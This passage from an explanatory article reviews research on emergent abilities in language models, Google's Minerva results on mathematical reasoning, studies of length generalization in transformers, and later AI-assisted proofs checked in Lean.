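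One reply is that the strict metric is often the one that matters. Wei argued, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer counts in arithmetic. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict when a given metric will rise sharply, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. These are good points about forecasting, but they don't show that anything sudden happens inside the model.

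The HumanEval results suggest that strict scoring doesn't always produce a jump. Each program passes or fails, yet Codex's pass rate rose smoothly with model size. The curve was probably smoother because the problems varied greatly in difficulty and because 200 programs per problem were enough to detect low success rates.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for real thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by their training loss on next-token prediction instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

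On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two versions of GSM8K, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On MMLU, an English exam set with four options per question, accuracy stayed around 25% until that point.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with smoother metrics. The probability the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. During that earlier improvement, the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but no better at choosing the correct option.

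This counters the claim that smoother metrics always remove the effect, but Du and colleagues did not report the same check for the maths problems, where answers are longer and the objection is strongest. Their curves bend upwards at the threshold and then climb gradually. This supports Wei's point that one can't extrapolate from weaker models, but it is not the near-instant change that Schaeffer and colleagues disputed. The 2.2 threshold isn't a general constant, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

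Du and colleagues suggested a connection with grokking. A large language model usually hasn't fitted its training data as a whole, but it may already have fitted some patterns in it, such as addition, and could later generalize on those. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming a jump, researchers use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for internal changes that precede it.

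The last check matters because a real jump in behaviour can come from gradual change inside the model, as in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in large language models reflect a real change in how the model works.

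## What did the Google papers find about mathematical reasoning and longer problems?

PaLM did fairly well on grade-school word problems but solved only 8.8% of MATH, a set of 12,000 harder problems from middle and high school mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) raised the score to 50.3% without changing the model's design. They trained PaLM further on mathematical text, called the result Minerva, had it solve each problem many times, and took the most common answer.

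### Training on intact formulas

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that software that prepares web pages for training often strips out the symbols and formatting that give an equation its meaning. The training text may then include a paragraph about E = mc² with the equation missing or garbled. The Minerva team kept the formulas, mostly in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use.

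The new data totaled 38.5 billion tokens, with 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from papers on the arXiv preprint server. Each source made up 47.5% of the training mix, and the other 5% was general text of the kind already used to train PaLM.

The team trained models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest trained for 29 days but processed only 26 billion tokens, less than one pass over the technical data, while the smallest processed 164 billion. Lewkowycz and colleagues called the largest model highly undertrained, so the method could probably score higher at that size.

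For MATH, the few-shot prompt contained four solved problems. Minerva then wrote its own working and a final answer, without a calculator. A program checked the final answer but not the working, and accepted any mathematically equal form, so 1/√3 and √3/3 both counted.

### How the voting works

In majority voting, the model randomly samples many solutions to one problem, and the most common final answer is chosen. One MATH problem is to find n when √400 = √81 + √n. The square roots are 20 and 9, so √n is 11 and n is 121. The smallest Minerva model dropped the root signs and got 400 − 81 = 319.

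Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered but hurts when it keeps making the same one. Suppose a model writes ten solutions, of which four end in the correct answer, 121, two end in 319, and the other four end in four different numbers. The vote gives 121, even though most of the solutions are wrong. If five of the ten had dropped the root signs, the vote would have given 319 instead.

Voting worked much better than choosing the solution to which the model gave the highest probability. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% with voting and 23.8% with the other method. The gains from voting leveled off quickly, and 64 solutions per problem gave 97% of the accuracy of much larger samples.

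### The scores

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam set. OCWCourses is a set of 272 university-level problems that the team collected from MIT's free course materials.

| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion | 8.8 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Minerva, 62 billion, one answer | 27.6 | 12.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
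| Minerva, 540 billion, one answer | 33.6 | 17.6 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| Minerva, 540 billion, voting | 50.3 | 30.8 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9 | none | 74.4 | 54.9 |

On MATH, the training data mattered more than model size. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved three times as many problems as a PaLM model almost nine times larger. On GSM8K, the extra training helped little, and most of the gain came from voting. PaLM with voting had already reached 74.4%, so the fair comparison is with Minerva's 78.5% with voting.

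Comparing Minerva with the old MATH record of 6.9% also overstates the improvement, because GPT-2, a much older model, set that record. When the team tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, it scored 19.1% with one answer per problem, compared with Minerva's 33.6%.

The "nearly a third" of undergraduate problems in the paper's abstract refers to the 30.8% score on OCWCourses, or about 84 problems. The score is only a rough guide to undergraduate science as a whole, because more than a third of the set came from a single course on solid-state chemistry and the team left out questions that asked for a proof. On Poland's national mathematics exam, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 57%, the same as the national average in 2021, and the largest model scored 65%.

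### Wrong answers, and right answers for wrong reasons

The team examined 201 problems that the 8-billion-parameter Minerva model got wrong and the 62-billion-parameter model got right. They attributed 82 of the errors to faulty reasoning, 70 to faulty calculation, 22 to misunderstanding the question, 16 to relying on a false fact, and only 4 to inventing mathematical objects. Because the larger model solved all of these problems, the errors may not be typical of those it still made.

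More seriously, the grading program gave full marks to any solution with the right final answer. The team read a sample of the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions by hand and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was 30% for the hardest of the five difficulty levels, though the team checked only 20 questions per level.

One problem was to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. There are 226 numbers in that range and four are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva wrongly treated 25³ and 250³ as the first and last cubes in the list, gave their logarithms as 4 and 7, and calculated 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 to get 222, which was marked correct.

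That solution came from a group where lucky answers were especially likely. With 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter model reached the right answer at least once on 84.5% of MATH, but voting selected it on only 43.4%. The team read 25 solutions to problems where the model had reached the right answer exactly once, and estimated that about 30% were false positives. This is a good reason to prefer voting to the Codex paper's pass@k score when nothing checks the working.

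### Had Minerva seen the answers?

The team ran three tests for memorization, all on the 62-billion model.

First, they took the 100 correctly solved problems with the strongest majorities and searched the mathematical web pages for matching text. They read the 250 closest passages and found none of the problems. Second, they changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems the model had solved and found no clear drop in accuracy. Third, they discarded solutions that resembled the official ones and counted the votes again. Accuracy held up even when they kept only solutions that were not very similar to the official ones.

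Together these tests make it unlikely that Minerva was mostly reciting solutions. But the search relied on BLEU, a text-similarity score that had worked poorly for Codex, and could miss a reworded problem. Twenty altered problems are also too few to detect a small effect. And a model could pass all three tests by learning a separate routine for each familiar type of problem, which takes more than memorization but doesn't require a general ability to reason.

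### Misra's part in Minerva

Minerva is Misra's best-documented research credit. Misra is listed last of the paper's fourteen authors, and a footnote credits Misra, Aitor Lewkowycz, Behnam Neyshabur and Guy Gur-Ari with "equal leadership and advising contribution". According to the contribution statement, the four advised and led the project from beginning to end.

According to the statement, Misra and Vinay Ramasesh collected OCWCourses and supervised the contractors who cleaned up the problems. They designed and ran the memorization tests with Ethan Dyer. Misra also helped with the evaluations, the experiments on voting and similar techniques, the analysis of mistakes and the writing. The statement credits others with preparing the training data and training the models. Dyer and Gur-Ari separately thank Misra for building the website for browsing Minerva's solutions.

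### The same problem, only longer

Minerva's arithmetic got much worse as the numbers got longer. The largest model correctly solved over 80% of 10-digit additions but a little over 20% of 18-digit ones. The method for adding is the same for both lengths, so a person who knows it should need more time for the longer sum but no new knowledge.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of failure directly. Misra is fifth of the ten authors, all of whom also worked on Minerva, and the paper doesn't list individual contributions. Both papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Google Research lists this one as an oral presentation.

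They defined a problem's length as the number of steps that change some state, and chose two tasks in which a simple rule works at any length. In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and says whether the number of 1s is even or odd. In the variable assignment task, it reads a short Python program whose variables are all true or false, and gives one variable's final value.

A scratchpad for parity records the running answer after each bit. Here is an eight-bit example from the paper:

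| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each 1 flips the running parity and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The last entry is 0, so the number of 1s is even (there are six). Each step needs only the next bit and the previous entry, however long the sequence is.

### Fine-tuning learned a shortcut

Anil and colleagues first fine-tuned LaMDA models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters to give the answer directly. On parity, the models trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and were tested on strings of up to 40. On variable assignment, they trained on programs with 3 to 8 operations and were tested on programs with up to 19. The models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but got rapidly worse at longer ones, and increasing model size more than 200-fold made little difference.

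In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% within that range but did no better than guessing outside it. They seem to have counted the 1s all at once and learned which answer goes with each count. Learning that 14 is even and 15 is odd in this way wouldn't help a model classify 25.

The result was similar for programs. The team trained a comparison model on programs with shuffled lines, so it couldn't learn to run the lines in order. On longer programs, the ordinary models did about as well as the comparison model.

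Testing a model on familiar lengths doesn't show whether it will do poorly on longer strings. Models with the same design, the same data and almost the same loss at familiar lengths performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate. In the grokking experiments, high validation accuracy was good evidence that a model had learned a rule, because the whole problem was one finite table. Here, a model that had learned a shortcut could also get a perfect validation score.

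### Why a scratchpad wasn't enough

Models fine-tuned to write scratchpads also failed on longer strings, even though a scratchpad breaks the task into identical small steps.

The team considered three explanations. The first two were that the models had not learned to handle positions further apart than any in training, and that they had learned to stop writing too early. To test both, the team padded the strings so that the total length, and the distance from each step to the bit it needed, stayed the same. Padding helped, but the models still failed.

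The third explanation was distraction by irrelevant tokens, and the evidence for it is much stronger. On long strings, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they did correctly on short strings. Accumulated errors can't explain these early mistakes. When the team hid every token that a step didn't need, in both the string and the scratchpad, the models reached perfect accuracy at every length tested. Hiding tokens in the string helped more than hiding them in the scratchpad.

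With everything else hidden, the models only had to combine one bit with one previous result, which has four possible cases. They could do this, but they had not learned how to find the right bit in a longer string.

### Why examples in the prompt helped

Few-shot prompting with a scratchpad worked far better on parity. The team rewrote the task as a story in which named people either flip a coin or don't, with each step numbered. Given a few solved examples of about four steps each, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could write correct solutions with up to 20 steps. Fine-tuning the same model on the coin problems, without examples in the prompt, made it better at short problems but worse at the longest ones.

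The paper summarizes the combinations roughly as follows:

| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer problems | Better with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Few-shot prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Few-shot prompting and scratchpad | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Near perfect | Near perfect on some tasks | Yes |

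With all three together, the error rate on the coin problems was roughly constant from step to step. Even so, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Adding examples to the fine-tuning made little difference on variable assignment. Anil and colleagues suggested that the combination only extends a skill the model already has, and LaMDA was poor at this task to begin with. The advantage also disappeared on the coin problem when they used a style of prompt that the original model handled badly, which supports this explanation.

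They concluded that models can learn some skills better from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning, even with unlimited data. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which came from two artificial tasks with about a million training examples each. The coin story may also have helped simply because it marks each step with a name and a number, whereas the 1s in a string of bits all look the same.

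### Later work on length

Later results fit that explanation. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues got standard transformers to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, using the right combination of data format and position encoding (the method that represents each token's position).

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) added a pointer to every step of the parity scratchpad, identifying the bit to read next. Models trained on strings of up to 30 bits could then handle longer ones, in tests of up to 60 bits. Near the upper end, for example at 55 bits, success depended on the random starting point of the training run.

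*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained models on parity scratchpads for 10 to 40 bits and tested them on up to 200. Its method, position coupling, gives matching position labels to tokens that belong together, such as a bit and the scratchpad step that uses it. Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced position coupling with more standard position encodings.

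So fine-tuned transformers can learn to solve longer problems, contrary to what the 2022 results might suggest. But in these experiments the researchers knew the rule in advance and gave the models a way to find the relevant token. This is much harder when nobody knows how to solve the problem.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

The perfect-cubes solution was accepted because nothing checked Minerva's reasoning. Dyer and Gur-Ari called this an important limitation and contrasted Minerva with formal systems such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean would reject a proof that 25³ is in a list ending at 250. They also saw an advantage in Minerva's informal approach, which can handle problems that are hard to state formally.

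By late 2026, AI systems were combining the two. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that mathematics was changing because AI could "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them from ordinary mathematical writing into a form a computer can check.

The problems have also changed, and now include open ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's new results on open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release covered 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that the company's AI produced the proof on October 18 and that a Lean version was ready the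 next day.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming four things:

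1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Minerva's graders could confirm only that a final answer was right, whereas these checks cover every step. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model can't have copied a solution from its training data.

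People still have to check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a proof checker can't do this. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For OpenAI's October 6 release, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal for research mathematics.

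A checked proof may also explain little. The Riemann proof came without a paper setting out the argument, so mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but still have to work out why from the code.
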